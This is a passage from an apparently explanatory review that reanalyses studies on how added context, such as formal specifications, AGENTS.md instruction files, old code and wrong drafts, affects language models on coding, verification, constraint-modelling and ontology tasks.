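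Memorization may also inflate the scores with the description alone. The problems are public, and their original wording could lead a model to reproduce a solution from its training data. That wording is still present when the specification is added, but the model might rely on it less. If so, part of the 16.8-point drop is a loss of recall rather than of problem-solving ability.

### How familiar the notation is

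Xie and colleagues attribute the loss to training data, which contains very many programming problems stated in words with solutions, but few formal specifications paired with code. The description therefore contains familiar hints about the algorithm, while the specification adds unfamiliar syntax and type distinctions.

If this explanation is right, models that know Verus better should lose less, and on the whole they do. The five models that were best at writing specifications from descriptions (scores of 17% to 57%) lost an average of 11.7 points when the prompt included a specification, while the other five (0.4% to 12%) lost 21.9. This is only a correlation across ten models, and the better specification writers are mostly stronger models overall. Gemini 3 Flash, a partial exception, was third best at writing specifications but lost 31% of the problems it had solved from the description,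 a larger share than either DeepSeek model lost. Knowing Verus would also help a model write the requested output, so either the paper's explanation or the change of output language could account for the pattern.

The paper also compares its solutions and specifications with about 2.7 million public Rust files. On average, 28.1% of the ten-token sequences in the solutions occur in those files, compared with only 6.1% of the sequences in the specifications. The low overlap is useful evidence that models had not memorised the specifications. It is weaker evidence that the notation is rare, because newly written specifications would share few exact sequences with older files even if Verus were common.

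Documentation and feedback seem to reduce the difficulty considerably. Agarwal and colleagues gave agents 581 Codeforces problems and asked for Verus specifications. The agents had Verus documentation, worked examples and a partly written file, and they could run the verifier and correct their drafts. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed all the tests for 77.8% of the problems. In VeriContest, where it had a single attempt and no tools, it scored 22.56%. The problems and grading differ, so the gap does not measure the effect of the help. But an agent that can compile its code would probably also catch an int in the wrong place, which would remove some of the loss in VeriContest. It would need tests to catch a slow or wrong program.

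### Words added to working code

Adding a description in ordinary words can also lower success, so unfamiliar notation cannot be the only reason a second description does harm. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reversed the task by giving three models 500 correct programs and asking them to write the specifications. A verifier then tried to prove that each program met its specification. Among specifications with correct syntax, it succeeded for 38.19% of those written from the code alone and 30.57% of those written from the code and a requirement in words.

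In one case, the requirement defined a rhombus recursively, with each size built from a smaller one. GPT-5.5 wrote a recursive specification, and the verifier could not complete the proof. When given only the code, the model copied the program's direct formula, and the proof succeeded at once. The added text was correct but its form was unsuited to the task, as with the slow programs in VeriContest.

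The lower success rate does not mean the specifications were worse. A specification that copies the program's formula is easy to prove, but it would also copy any mistake in that formula. The recursive version was closer to the stated requirement, and a person checking the program might prefer it.

### Java and TLA+

*SpecEval* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported that wrong information beside correct information can mislead models. It tested six models, now outdated, on 204 Java programs with specifications in JML, a notation similar in purpose to that of Verus. In one task, the models judged whether a single specification was correct. In another, they chose the best of four specifications, where the wrong options were mostly slight alterations of the right one. CodeLlama scored 57.84% on the first task and 31.37% on the second, and Ma and colleagues suggest that the similar options misled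 it.

But random guessing scores 50% on the first task and 25% on the second. CodeLlama was about 8 points above chance on one and 6 on the other, so its accuracy hardly dropped relative to chance. GPT-4 scored higher with four options (89.71% against 81.37%). The wrong options are also part of the choice task, not added context that a prompt could leave out.

The same study has better evidence that text which teaches a notation can help. With two worked examples in the prompt instead of none, CodeLlama's accuracy at filling gaps in specifications rose from 3.43% to 21.08%, and the share of correct specifications among those it wrote from scratch rose from 6.21% to 55.22%. The examples also showed the model how to present its answer, so some of the gain may not come from learning JML. But with examples, Magicoder's score on the judging task fell from 55.39% to 44.12%.

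Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, tested TLA+, an even rarer notation that describes how the parts of a system change state over time. Its public collection has only a few hundred modules. They asked 25 open models to write 26 specifications under four prompting strategies, with one run each. A parser checked the syntax, and a program called a model checker then explored the states that a specification allows.

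| Strategy | What the prompt contains | Correct syntax |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | Three examples and comments in words | 26.6% |
| Progressive | The same, plus instructions for each part of the specification | 24.9% |
| Fill in the middle | The first and last 30% of the true specification | 14.2% |
| Half completion | The first half of the true specification, with comments and settings | 12.2% |

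The extra instructions in the progressive strategy made almost no difference on average, but results for individual models changed a lot. Llama 3.2 1B went from 2 correct files to 12, while Qwen3 30B went from 23 to 11. Across all models, gains of 46 files nearly offset losses of 57. The two strategies that supplied part of the true specification did worse, but they also left out the three examples, so the partial specification may not be the reason.

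The paper's main claim about prompting is that only the progressive strategy produced specifications that passed the model checker, at a rate of 8.6%. But the other three strategies scored zero mostly because of technical failures, such as modules the checker could not find, and GPT-5 passed 7 of 26 in a separate run with the few-shot strategy. The data therefore do not show that step-by-step instructions are necessary.

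The results on model size are also less uniform than the paper's claim that the 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 beat the 70-billion version under every strategy. The smaller model produced more files with correct syntax under the few-shot strategy (22 against 0) and the progressive one (15 against 3), but the two tied at filling in the middle, and the larger one was ahead at half completion (3 against 1). Among the Qwen3 models, the largest was clearly better under the progressive strategy. These results give no reason to prefer small models in general.

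The errors are consistent with models falling back on familiar notation. Under the progressive strategy, 12.6% of the files contained semicolons, which many programming languages require but TLA+ does not allow. Models also wrote mathematical symbols such as ∈ where the parser requires typed substitutes such as "\in". GPT-5 wrote correct syntax in all 26 few-shot attempts, but 19 of the specifications did not pass the model checker.

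## Long instructions for constraint modelling and coding agents

The step-by-step instructions in the TLA+ experiment hardly changed the average result, but those models worked without tools in a largely unfamiliar notation. Tests on constraint problems and real code repositories show the effect of long instructions on recent models more clearly.

Constraint programming solves a problem by describing the solution instead of the steps that lead to it. Like the optimisation models described earlier, a constraint model has variables and constraints for a solver. It also gives each variable a domain (the values it may take), and it doesn't need an objective. In the workshop problem, the domain of x would be the whole numbers from 0 to 6.

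### Modelling advice and documentation

*DCP-Bench-Open* (Michailidis, Tsouros and Guns, 2025) compared three sets of standing instructions on 164 constraint problems stated in words. The collection extends CP-Bench, which had 101 problems. The shortest instructions gave only the task and the output format. The second set added general modelling advice and a template, and the third also listed the modelling tool's functions with a line of documentation for each. Seven models wrote programs for the Python libraries CPMpy and OR-Tools, and for MiniZinc.

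Models were consistently more accurate with some guidance than with none. Adding the documentation to the advice raised accuracy for five of the seven models with CPMpy and four with OR-Tools. With MiniZinc, it raised accuracy for only two models, and average accuracy fell slightly. Each model answered each problem once in this test, so chance could explain the smaller changes.

With more guidance, fewer programs crashed but more gave wrong answers. The guidance didn't necessarily cause modelling errors, because a program that crashes can't give a wrong answer. If guidance fixes 20 crashing programs and 8 of them model the problem wrongly, wrong answers rise by 8 even though no working program got worse.

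Sample data in the prompt may have lowered accuracy. For 23 problems, Michailidis and colleagues ran each program on the data shown in the prompt and then on hidden data for the same problem. GPT-5.1's programs solved 78.3% of the problems with the sample data but only 60.9% with all the data sets, a difference of four problems. Some programs had the sample's size built into them, which is over-aggregation in the sense used here. However, the model also needs the sample to learn how the data is arranged, and the researchers didn't test prompts without it.

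### A guide of under 50 lines

In *CP-Agent*, Szeider (2025) gave the 101 CP-Bench problems to an agent that could run Python, read the error messages and try again. Its knowledge of constraint modelling came from a guide in the prompt. In the paper's first version, this guide had about 700 lines, including a compulsory four-step procedure, a catalogue of problem types with sample code, debugging tips and a 12-item checklist. The 2026 revision uses a guide of under 50 lines. With this guide and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent solved all 101 problems in each of three runs.

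The revision states that the short guide outperformed an earlier one of about 800 lines, but it gives no success rate, cost or running time for the long guide. The first version of the paper had also reported all 101 problems solved, with the 700-line guide and the older Claude Sonnet 4. The short guide can't have improved on that score, though it may have been cheaper or more reliable over repeated runs. The published results therefore show that this agent could do without most of the long guide, but not that the extra 750 lines did any harm.

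The short guide also came with longer problem statements. Szeider clarified 31 of them, gave every problem a schema that fixed the names and types of the outputs, and corrected 19 of the reference models used for checking. One of the clarified problems asks how strongly a sequence of +1s and −1s resembles a shifted copy of itself. The original text didn't make clear whether the sequence wraps around at the end. For +1, +1, −1 and a shift of one place, the products of neighbours add up to 1 − 1 = 0 without wrapping. Wrapping adds the product of the last and first numbers, which makes the total −1. A model can't reliably solve the problem unless the statement specifies whether to wrap, so the clarification is not added context as defined here.

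### An optional to-do list

Szeider also tested a tool that lets the agent keep a list of pending and finished tasks. The tool adds instructions to the prompt, and every update to the list stays in the conversation. Szeider ran a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 20 easy and 20 hard problems, three times per problem with the tool and three times without it.

| Problems | Solved without the list | Solved with the list |
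|---|---|---|
| Easy | 59 of 60 runs | 60 of 60 runs |
| Hard | 52 of 60 runs | 45 of 60 runs |

On the easy problems, the list led to one more success, but it nearly tripled the average number of tokens, from 15,000 to 44,000, and doubled the running time.

With the to-do list, three hard problems gained four successful runs between them, including a crossword-like number puzzle that the agent had never solved without the list. Five other hard problems lost eleven, nine of them on three problems that each went from three successes to none. The net loss was seven runs, but randomly swapping the results with and without the list for each problem would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about a third of the time. The drop is therefore weak evidence that to-do lists harm agents in general.

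In one of the three reversals, a basketball scheduling problem, the list may have done harm by making the agent stop too early. The agent used an average of 752,000 tokens without the list and solved the problem every time, but used only 181,000 with it and always failed. The difference may also be partly due to chance, since Haiku solved this problem in only one run out of three in a separate test in the same paper.

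### Asking for efficient programs

Instructions can also give the model a second goal. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write programs for 100 constraint problems, first with a prompt that asked for a correct solution and then with one that encouraged efficiency. For MiniZinc, they added two sentences that recommended techniques such as tighter bounds and redundant constraints. For Python, they replaced the explicit request to "produce a correct solver" with a list of five recommendations.

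They ran each program on many sets of data, 2,565 in all. The table gives the percentage solved correctly with the first prompt and then with the second.

| Form of the program | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | 63.4 → 63.0 | 60.6 → 64.0 | 29.1 → 29.5 |
| Python with OR-Tools | 70.2 → 71.1 | 71.6 → 72.2 | 43.9 → 36.5 |
| MiniZinc | 52.2 → 54.1 | 54.4 → 50.8 | 30.0 → 26.9 |

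Five of the nine scores rose and four fell. Each score comes from about 100 programs, one per problem, and changing a single program can alter the result for dozens of data sets. Most of the score changes could therefore come from a few programs. The clearest loss was with OR-Tools, where DeepSeek's score fell by 7.4 points. Its programs returned slightly more answers than before, but the share of data sets with a wrong answer rose from 8.4% to 17.3%.

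The programs also gained little speed. The typical improvement was between 3% and 12%, and in the two Python forms it was close to zero. In those forms, 40% to 63% of the data sets that both programs solved took longer with the second prompt. About half would take longer if the prompt had no effect and running times varied by chance.

Wang and colleagues read the programs to find the errors. In one recurring error, the model added a limit to shorten the search without proving that the limit was valid. In the workshop problem, for example, a model might add the rule that profit cannot exceed 26. This is true for the present data, but if the production limit rises to 15, the rule excludes the best plan, which earns 36. DeepSeek wrote unproven limits into 19 of its OR-Tools programs, and its accuracy on those problems was on average 6.7 points lower than with the first prompt. GPT-5.3-Codex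 did so in 11 programs and gained 2.8 points, apparently because its limits were usually correct. The request for efficiency did harm when a model responded by adding limits it could not check.

The researchers also examined wrong answers from OR-Tools programs generated with the first prompt, on the 12 problems with the most answers contradicting the reference model. They attributed 38% of these errors to the language model dropping one or two constraints from a long problem statement, and 36% to an ambiguous output format. The format errors support Szeider's decision to add output schemas. The dropped constraints may be an effect of length, but the researchers didn't test shorter statements of the same problems.

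### Constraints lost in a new story

Models can also omit constraints when the problem statement stays about the same length. Pellegrino and Mauro recorded what the models left out when familiar constraint problems were given a new story. GPT-4 modelled nine of the eleven original problems correctly, six with a new story, and three when a distracting sentence was added as well. Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 showed the same pattern of decline.

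The Golomb ruler problem asks for marks on a ruler such that no two pairs of marks are the same distance apart. When Pellegrino and Mauro turned the marks into signal beacons along a path, GPT-4 compared only the distances between neighbouring beacons. Beacons at 0, 1, 3 and 6 satisfy this weaker rule, with gaps of 1, 2 and 3, but the first and third beacons are as far apart as the third and fourth. When they retold a problem about loading boxes onto a ship as one about hanging paintings, GPT-4 assumed the paintings were square and ignored their second dimension. In the secret shopper problem, all three models left out the rule that each worker must receive different visitors.

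The distracting sentences mostly led language models to add something to their constraint models. When told that beacons differ in range and cost, GPT-4 and Claude 4 added a constraint on cost. DeepSeek-R1 recognised the Golomb ruler problem behind the story and kept its correct constraint model. Recognising a familiar problem can therefore protect a language model from a distraction, although familiar words seemed to trigger unsuitable solutions in the Luxembourg study.

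Some of the constraint models marked as incorrect may still solve the original problem. One problem asks for a set of smaller squares that exactly fills a large one. Its new version, about a park, included a wish to minimise unused area as a distractor. All three language models turned the task into an optimisation problem, which counted as an error. But if the squares can fill the park exactly, an arrangement with the least unused area also solves the original problem.

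### Instruction files in code repositories

Many developers now keep standing instructions for coding agents in their repositories, usually in files named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found at least one of these files in the main folder of 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active repositories. A typical file might describe the project's layout, the commands that run its tests and the conventions for new code.

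In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether instruction files help agents complete real tasks. They used SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 tasks from popular Python projects. None of these projects had an instruction file, so the researchers had each agent write one. They also built CTXBENCH, a collection of 138 tasks from 12 less popular repositories whose developers had supplied a file, averaging 641 words. On the CTXBENCH tasks, they compared agents' performance with no file, with a file written by the agent's own model, and with the developers' file. A task counted as solved only if the changed code passed all the tests.

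| Model (CTXBENCH) | No file | File written by the model | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

On average, the files written by models lowered success by about 2 points on CTXBENCH and 0.5 on SWE-bench Lite, and the developers' files raised it by 2.4. None of these changes was statistically significant. The developers' files did better than the models' files by about 4 points (the paper's 7% is the relative difference), with a p-value of 0.038. This was the smallest of four p-values, and the difference would no longer be significant after correcting for four comparisons.

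These results leave open whether the files affect success. For the developers' files, the data (p = 0.21) are compatible with anything from a loss of about one point to a gain of about six. The evidence that the models' files lower success is also inconclusive. Claude's drop from 73.2% to 65.2% amounts to 11 tasks and is worth retesting, but it is the largest of eight such comparisons, each based on one run per task.

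The higher cost is much better established. The models' files raised the average cost per task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBENCH, and the developers' files raised it by about 19%. All three increases were statistically significant.

### Followed but not useful

The agents acted on the instruction files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for installing and running Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. With an instruction file, agents also ran more tests, searched more and read more files, and GPT-5.2 used 14% to 22% more reasoning tokens. Added text had shortened the models' reasoning in the experiment with Shakespeare's plays, but the plays contained no instructions for extra work.

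Gloaguen and colleagues found that instruction files did not meaningfully reduce the number of steps an agent took before it first opened or changed a file that the real solution had modified, even though most of the instruction files written by models contained an overview of the repository. For GPT-5.1 mini, the files increased this number, partly because the agent kept searching for the instruction file and rereading it, although its text was already in the prompt.

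The overviews may still help in ways this measure misses. When the researchers removed them from the models' files, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 68.1% to 62.3% on CTXBENCH but hardly changed on SWE-bench Lite. The drop on CTXBENCH amounts to eight tasks and could be due to chance. Removing the instructions about testing did not significantly affect success rates, but it cut the cost by 21% on CTXBENCH and 16% on SWE-bench Lite.

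A likely reason the model-written files didn't help is that they repeated information already in the repository. When the researchers deleted all other documentation from the CTXBENCH repositories, these files raised success by an average of 2.7 points across the three agents tested. The agents had written the files before the deletion, so the files still contained some of the deleted information. In an ordinary repository, an agent can look up that information when it needs it.

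### A smaller comparison of two agents

A second study, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026), reached a similar result with newer models. It tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 15 tasks and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 on 17, all from three Python repositories. Each agent worked without instructions, with the full AGENTS.md file in its prompt, or with a set of topic pages that it could open when needed. Each agent attempted each of its tasks three times per condition, for 288 runs in total.

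| Agent | No instructions | Full file in the prompt | Pages on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

Claude's gain is a single run out of 45, and Codex's largest loss is three out of 51. Most tasks passed every time or failed every time, whatever the condition, so few could show an effect. Khatri calculates that the experiment would detect a true difference of 30 points only 57% of the time, and that reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take about 120 to 200 tasks. The paper also bounds the possible effect at 10 points for Claude and 15 for Codex, but Khatri calls these bounds descriptive, and they offer little assurance with so few tasks.

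The study's account of why agents failed is more useful. In four near misses, where the agent's code failed only a few tests, Khatri found no missing fact that a general instruction file could have supplied. In one, the task required the program to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent's code reacted only after a request had failed. A sentence asking for early renewal might have helped, but it would belong in that task's description.

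### Instructions that earn their place

An instruction is most likely to be worth including when it gives the agent a fact that it would not guess or would need extra work to find. One of Khatri's repositories has a test suite that takes more than 20 minutes, and its AGENTS.md file warns about this. With the file in the prompt, Claude ran the full suite an average of 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67, and the average time per attempt fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. This result comes from only five tasks, and Codex did not become faster, but the warning is a plausible reason for Claude's improvement because it addresses a specific waste of time. According to Khatri, *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, an earlier paired comparison, also reported shorter running times and fewer output tokens with such files. A file can therefore save or waste money, depending on whether it reduces unnecessary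 work or adds more work.

Unusual conventions also belong in the file. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, told Claude Code to begin every new or changed function with the comment "// @tracked". In sessions without the instruction, none of 1,669 functions had this comment, so the rule changed what the agent did. Across 1,650 sessions, McMillan varied the length of the file from 25 to 500 lines, moved the rule to different positions and sometimes added a second file that contradicted it. None of these changes detectably affected how often the agent followed the rule.

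Compliance depended more on the task, with a gap of 26.2 points between two of them. It also tended to fall as the agent wrote more functions in a session. These results suggest that long instruction files do little harm, but the rule tested was extremely simple. A long file might still make an agent neglect a rule that requires judgement.

There is no good evidence yet for a standard list of what instruction files should contain. In *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026) had agents rebuild five small Python libraries from instruction files alone. They tried all 31 combinations of five kinds of content, including an overview, descriptions of functions and steps for rebuilding the library. Including everything did not reliably produce better code, and the most successful kind of content differed between the two models. But there were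 too few successes to rank the combinations, since only 12.99% of GPT-5.4's libraries (about 20 across all 31 combinations) passed all their tests, and none of Gemma 4's did.

A precise description of the task itself made a much larger difference. To check how they had built CTXBENCH, Gloaguen and colleagues had a language model rewrite the SWE-bench Lite tasks as detailed reports with the expected behaviour and steps to reproduce the problem. Without any instruction file, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and Qwen3-30B-Coder's from 30.3% to 46.9%. The rewriting model had access to the real solution, so it may have included some hints despite an instruction not to reveal it. Much of the added detail may also have been needed to determine what the tests would accept, as with the clarified statements in CP-Bench.

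## Earlier code and partial models as context

A coding agent often starts with someone else's work, such as an old program, a half-built model or a failed attempt. Unlike an instruction file, this material is already part of an answer. A language model can reuse its structure but may also reuse its mistakes. In the workshop example, a colleague's half-finished program might save the language model the work of reading the data but still contain last year's limit of 8 items.

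### Old code in optimisation projects

*OR-Space* (Zhou, Lu et al., 2026) tested 20 language models on 100 industrial optimisation problems. Each problem is a folder with a business document, data tables and, in some tasks, code. In the "build" task, the language model writes an optimisation model from the document and the data. In the "revise" task, the business requirements have changed, and the language model also sees code written for the original requirements, which the researchers call a heuristic. The Gurobi solver then runs the result. An answer counts as correct if its optimal value is within 1% of the reference, and each problem is worth one percentage point of accuracy.

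| Model | Build from scratch | Revise with old code in view | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 78% | +25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59% | 79% | +20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 81% | +9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67% | 71% | +4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32% | 20% | −12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 45% | −23 |

Sixteen of the 20 models scored higher on the revise task. However, the two tasks have different requirements and correct answers, so the score differences do not isolate the effect of the added code. If the revised problems are harder, the code helped more than the scores in the table indicate.

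The large drop for Gemini 3 Flash also appears with only one solver, Gurobi. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the tests with three other solvers, it scored 13 to 21 points higher on the revise task than on the build task. GPT-5.4 gained with all four. The drop probably has more to do with how Gemini 3 Flash's programs worked with Gurobi than with the model being "context-poisoned", as Zhou and colleagues describe it. A model that cannot tell useful old code from useless old code should have that trouble with every solver. The choice of solver can also change scores greatly within a single task. GPT-5-mini scored 66% on the build task with one solver and 8% with another.

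To compare models whose prompts grew by different amounts, the researchers divide the difference between the two scores by the number of added tokens and multiply by 1,000. GPT-5.4 gained 11.9 points per thousand added tokens, while Gemini 3 Flash lost 11.9. The GPT-5.4 figure implies that its prompts grew by about 1,700 tokens. The per-token measure has the same weaknesses as the scores it comes from. Gemini 3 Flash gained 21 points with the HiGHS solver, so if its prompts were the same length, it would score about +11 on this measure instead of −11.9. The added tokens also include more than old code, because the request changed too.

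### Adding a written formulation

A cleaner comparison adds a written mathematical formulation while keeping the revise task and the old code the same. The table shows the average change across the 20 models.

| Solver | Code only | Code and formulation | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 57.4% | 64.8% | +7.4 |
| COPT | 49.1% | 52.4% | +3.2 |
| PuLP | 59.0% | 62.1% | +3.1 |
| HiGHS | 52.1% | 48.6% | −3.5 |

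The gain with Gurobi is broad, as 16 of the 20 models improved. The loss with HiGHS is less certain. The paper's scores for individual models give an average loss of 2.4 points, not 3.5. Most of that loss comes from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which fell from 63% to 35%, and Qwen3.5-27B, which fell from 47% to 31%. The average score of the other models barely changed.

With three of the four solvers, models that saw only the formulation scored 1.5 to 5.5 points lower than with only the code, but with Gurobi they scored 1.6 points higher. This fits the researchers' explanation that the two texts supply different information. The formulation describes the mathematical structure, while the code also shows how to load the data and match up the tables.

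The gains contrast with the losses from adding a Verus specification, but the Verus prompt also asked for a different kind of program. The prompts with and without the formulation asked for the same Python program.

### Traces of copying

Some errors show that models copied parts of the old code that did not fit the new program. The share of submissions that failed because of an undefined name rose from 0.2% in the build task to 2.2% in the revise task. Zhou and colleagues trace these failures to models that reused a variable from the old code without defining it again. Failures because of a missing software module rose from 0.4% to 2.8%, which they trace to copied lines that load modules the new program cannot use.

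These errors are good evidence of copying, but they are rare. Their combined rate rose by 4.4 percentage points, while about 43% of submissions in the revise task failed. Wrong optimal values were much more common, at 19.1%. Some of those may also come from copied constraints, but the error type alone cannot show where a wrong constraint came from.

### A pilot-training plan with the wrong objective

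Models also made serious errors when they had no completed program to copy. One build task describes a two-year plan to train fighter pilots. The data list 10 jets in the first year and 15 in the second, and each jet can train 5 pilots a year, so the reference answer is 5 × (10 + 15) = 125 trained pilots.

Gemini 3.1 Pro divided the jets into training jets and combat jets and maximised the number of combat jets. It also limited the number of combat jets in the second year by the training capacity, which refers to pilots. The program ran, and the solver reported an optimal value of 25. This is a grounding error, in which a model connects a number or term in the files to the wrong thing in the real situation.

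The researchers examined all 28 of this model's failures in the build task. They attributed 39.3% to connecting data wrongly, 28.6% to invented constraints and 21.4% to mistakes in the mathematical modelling. In another case, a textile factory wanted to meet its sales targets with as little overtime as possible. The data included profit figures, and the model maximised profit instead, giving an answer of 255,000 when the reference answer was 5. This looks like over-aggregation, because the model based its objective on figures that happened to be in the data.

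### All the files in one prompt

If added text were harmful in itself, putting every file into the prompt should make such errors more common. Zhou and colleagues tried this with six models. In the normal version, the models had to find and open the files themselves. In the other, one long prompt contained the folder list and the full text of every document, table and program.

The single prompt raised the average score by 8.2 points on the build task and by 12.2 points on the revise task, and no model did worse on either. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 81% to 94% on the revise task. GPT-4o, the weakest of the six, rose from 25% to 44% on the build task. The average hardly changed on a third task, which asked for short explanations of a solution.

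Including the files in the prompt probably helped because the model no longer had to find them or check column names. A model that never opens a table can only guess its contents. The comparison doesn't show that a longer context is better, because a model that opens files one by one also ends up with their text in its context, along with its own commands. The problems were also small, but in the LOCA-bench tests, where the data reached 256,000 tokens, agents that kept their data outside the prompt did better.

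### Building an ontology with and without memory

When a model builds something large in steps, its earlier output becomes added context. In *Ontology Generation using Large Language Models*, Lippolis, Saeedizade and colleagues (2025) compared ways of handling this output when a model generates an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a field and how they relate. The researchers define an ontology as a set of classes (such as "employee"), object properties (which link things, such as "works for"), data properties (which attach values, such as a start date) and axioms (logical rules about all of these).

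The requirements are questions that the ontology must make it possible to answer, such as "When did this person start work?", together with a short story that explains the setting. A requirement counts as modelled if the ontology contains everything needed to write a database query for it.

The experiment involved three methods, all of which handle one question at a time:

- CQbyCQ, from an earlier study, shows the model the ontology built so far and merges each new part into it.
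- Memoryless CQbyCQ shows only the story and the current question, which shortens the input by about 60%. It merges all the separate parts at the end.
- Ontogenia also carries the growing ontology along, but adds standard design patterns and a five-step procedure in which the model reviews its own work.

With GPT-4, Memoryless CQbyCQ modelled 91% of 100 questions and Ontogenia 84%. These scores can't show the effect of memory, because each question was a separate task with no earlier ontology to carry along. In a more relevant test, on 45 questions from three stories about a theatre, music and a hospital, GPT-4 modelled a larger share with the memoryless method than with the original CQbyCQ. Lippolis and colleagues suggest that the partial ontology may have lowered the model's performance, but they took the CQbyCQ results from the earlier study.

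The best results came from Ontogenia, a method with memory. Using OpenAI's o1-preview, it produced ontologies in which two experts judged 96% to 100% of the questions adequately modelled, depending on the story. The range for the memoryless method was 73% to 90%. Ontogenia's design patterns and review steps may explain its lead, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory either. It does show that a method can carry a partial model along and still produce good results.

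Leaving out the earlier parts also makes merging harder. A model that is not given an existing property may create a second one for the same purpose, such as "employedSince" beside "employmentStartDate". With GPT-4, 26% to 39% of the classes from the memoryless method were superfluous, compared with 0% to 14% for CQbyCQ.

Merging can also create logical errors from parts that were correct separately. Suppose one part states that anything with a start date is an employee, and another that anything with a start date is a concert. The merged ontology then implies that everything with a start date is both an employee and a concert. An automatic checker found 23 cases of multiple statements like these in the memoryless GPT-4 ontologies and none in those from CQbyCQ. With o1-preview, the memoryless method produced only one. All the models in this experiment are now old, but the trade-off doesn't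 depend on their age, because without the earlier parts a model has no record of the names it has already used.

### Wrong drafts in the prompt

The material in these experiments was mostly usable. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the earlier work is wrong. They gave models a problem with one or two incorrect solutions and asked them to check each solution step by step, then write a new one. The incorrect solutions were real attempts by strong open models, and the researchers kept only problems that these models sometimes solved and sometimes failed.

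The study covered 11 models and eight sets of tasks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and puzzles. Open models typically lost 10 to 20 points, and some lost much more. On Game of 24, a number puzzle, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 41.6% with one wrong draft in its context.

The evidence for the strongest models is much weaker, because the researchers tested GPT-5 and two Gemini models only on competition mathematics, with 10 to 21 problems per set. With one wrong draft, GPT-5's results ranged from a gain of 1.2 points to a loss of 6.3, and Gemini 3 Pro lost between 0 and 3.9. A loss of 6.3 points on 21 problems is little more than one problem.

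The main test had no control with unrelated text of the same length. This matters because *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* found that unrelated fragments lowered accuracy about as much as wrong solutions did. Length cannot be the whole cause, since correct drafts usually raised accuracy in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. However, a correct draft also gives away the answer.

### How a draft shapes the next answer

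The structure of the new answers gives better evidence that the content of the drafts matters. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Any answer can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and an operation at each join. The tree edit distance between two answers is the smallest number of changes (inserting, deleting or relabelling a point on the tree) that turns one tree into the other.

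Suppose the numbers are 6, 4, 1 and 1, and the wrong draft is (6 × 4) + (1 + 1) = 26. The correct answer (6 × 4) + (1 − 1) changes one sign, so its distance from the draft is 1. Another correct answer, (6 × 4) × (1 × 1), changes two signs, so its distance is 2. A small distance therefore shows that an answer is similar to the draft, but not that the answer is wrong.

The models gave new answers closer to the wrong draft when they had seen it than when they had not. This pattern remained when the researchers removed the prompt's permission to reuse sound ideas, so that permission alone does not explain the similarity. The similarity measure applies only to this puzzle, because most programs and proofs have no single simple tree to compare.

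When gpt-oss-20b repeatedly received its own last answer as a draft to revise, its average accuracy gradually declined. Taking a majority vote among separate fresh attempts steadily improved accuracy.

### Labels, filters and retraining

Cheng and colleagues tried several remedies. The simplest was to state repeatedly in the prompt that the draft was incorrect. In another, the model first rewrote the draft. In another, it first outlined its own strategy and then kept only the draft's steps that seemed correct and useful. The table gives accuracy on CRUXEval-I, a set of questions about how short programs behave.

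| Model | No draft | Wrong draft | Draft labelled wrong | Draft rewritten | Draft filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.2% | 81.0% | 80.6% | 82.0% | 87.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 61.3% | 42.4% | 48.7% | 61.2% | 49.7% |
| Nemotron-32B | 77.1% | 53.7% | 68.6% | 67.5% | 73.8% |
| Nemotron-7B | 43.6% | 35.3% | 39.4% | 48.3% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.8% | 54.9% | 67.2% | 65.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.5% | 40.1% | 51.6% | 49.0% | 51.8% |

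The label helped five of the six models, but none scored as well as it had without a draft. On MMLU questions, by contrast, most models did better with a labelled wrong draft than with no draft, probably because the label rules out one of the options.

Rewriting and filtering also helped, but they at least doubled the cost. The gain for gpt-oss-120b may have little to do with filtering, because the prompts for the cleaned-up drafts also no longer asked the model to check the draft. Removing that request while keeping the wrong draft unchanged raised this model's score from 81.0% to 87.1%, almost the same as with the filter.

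Noticing the error did not always prevent the loss of accuracy either. In attempts where they had correctly judged the draft to be wrong, the Nemotron models did about as well as without a draft, or better, on most tasks. In the same kind of attempt, gpt-oss-20b scored only 28.5% on one set of olympiad problems, against 51.9% without a draft. It scored this low even though selecting these attempts favours problems with easily recognised errors.

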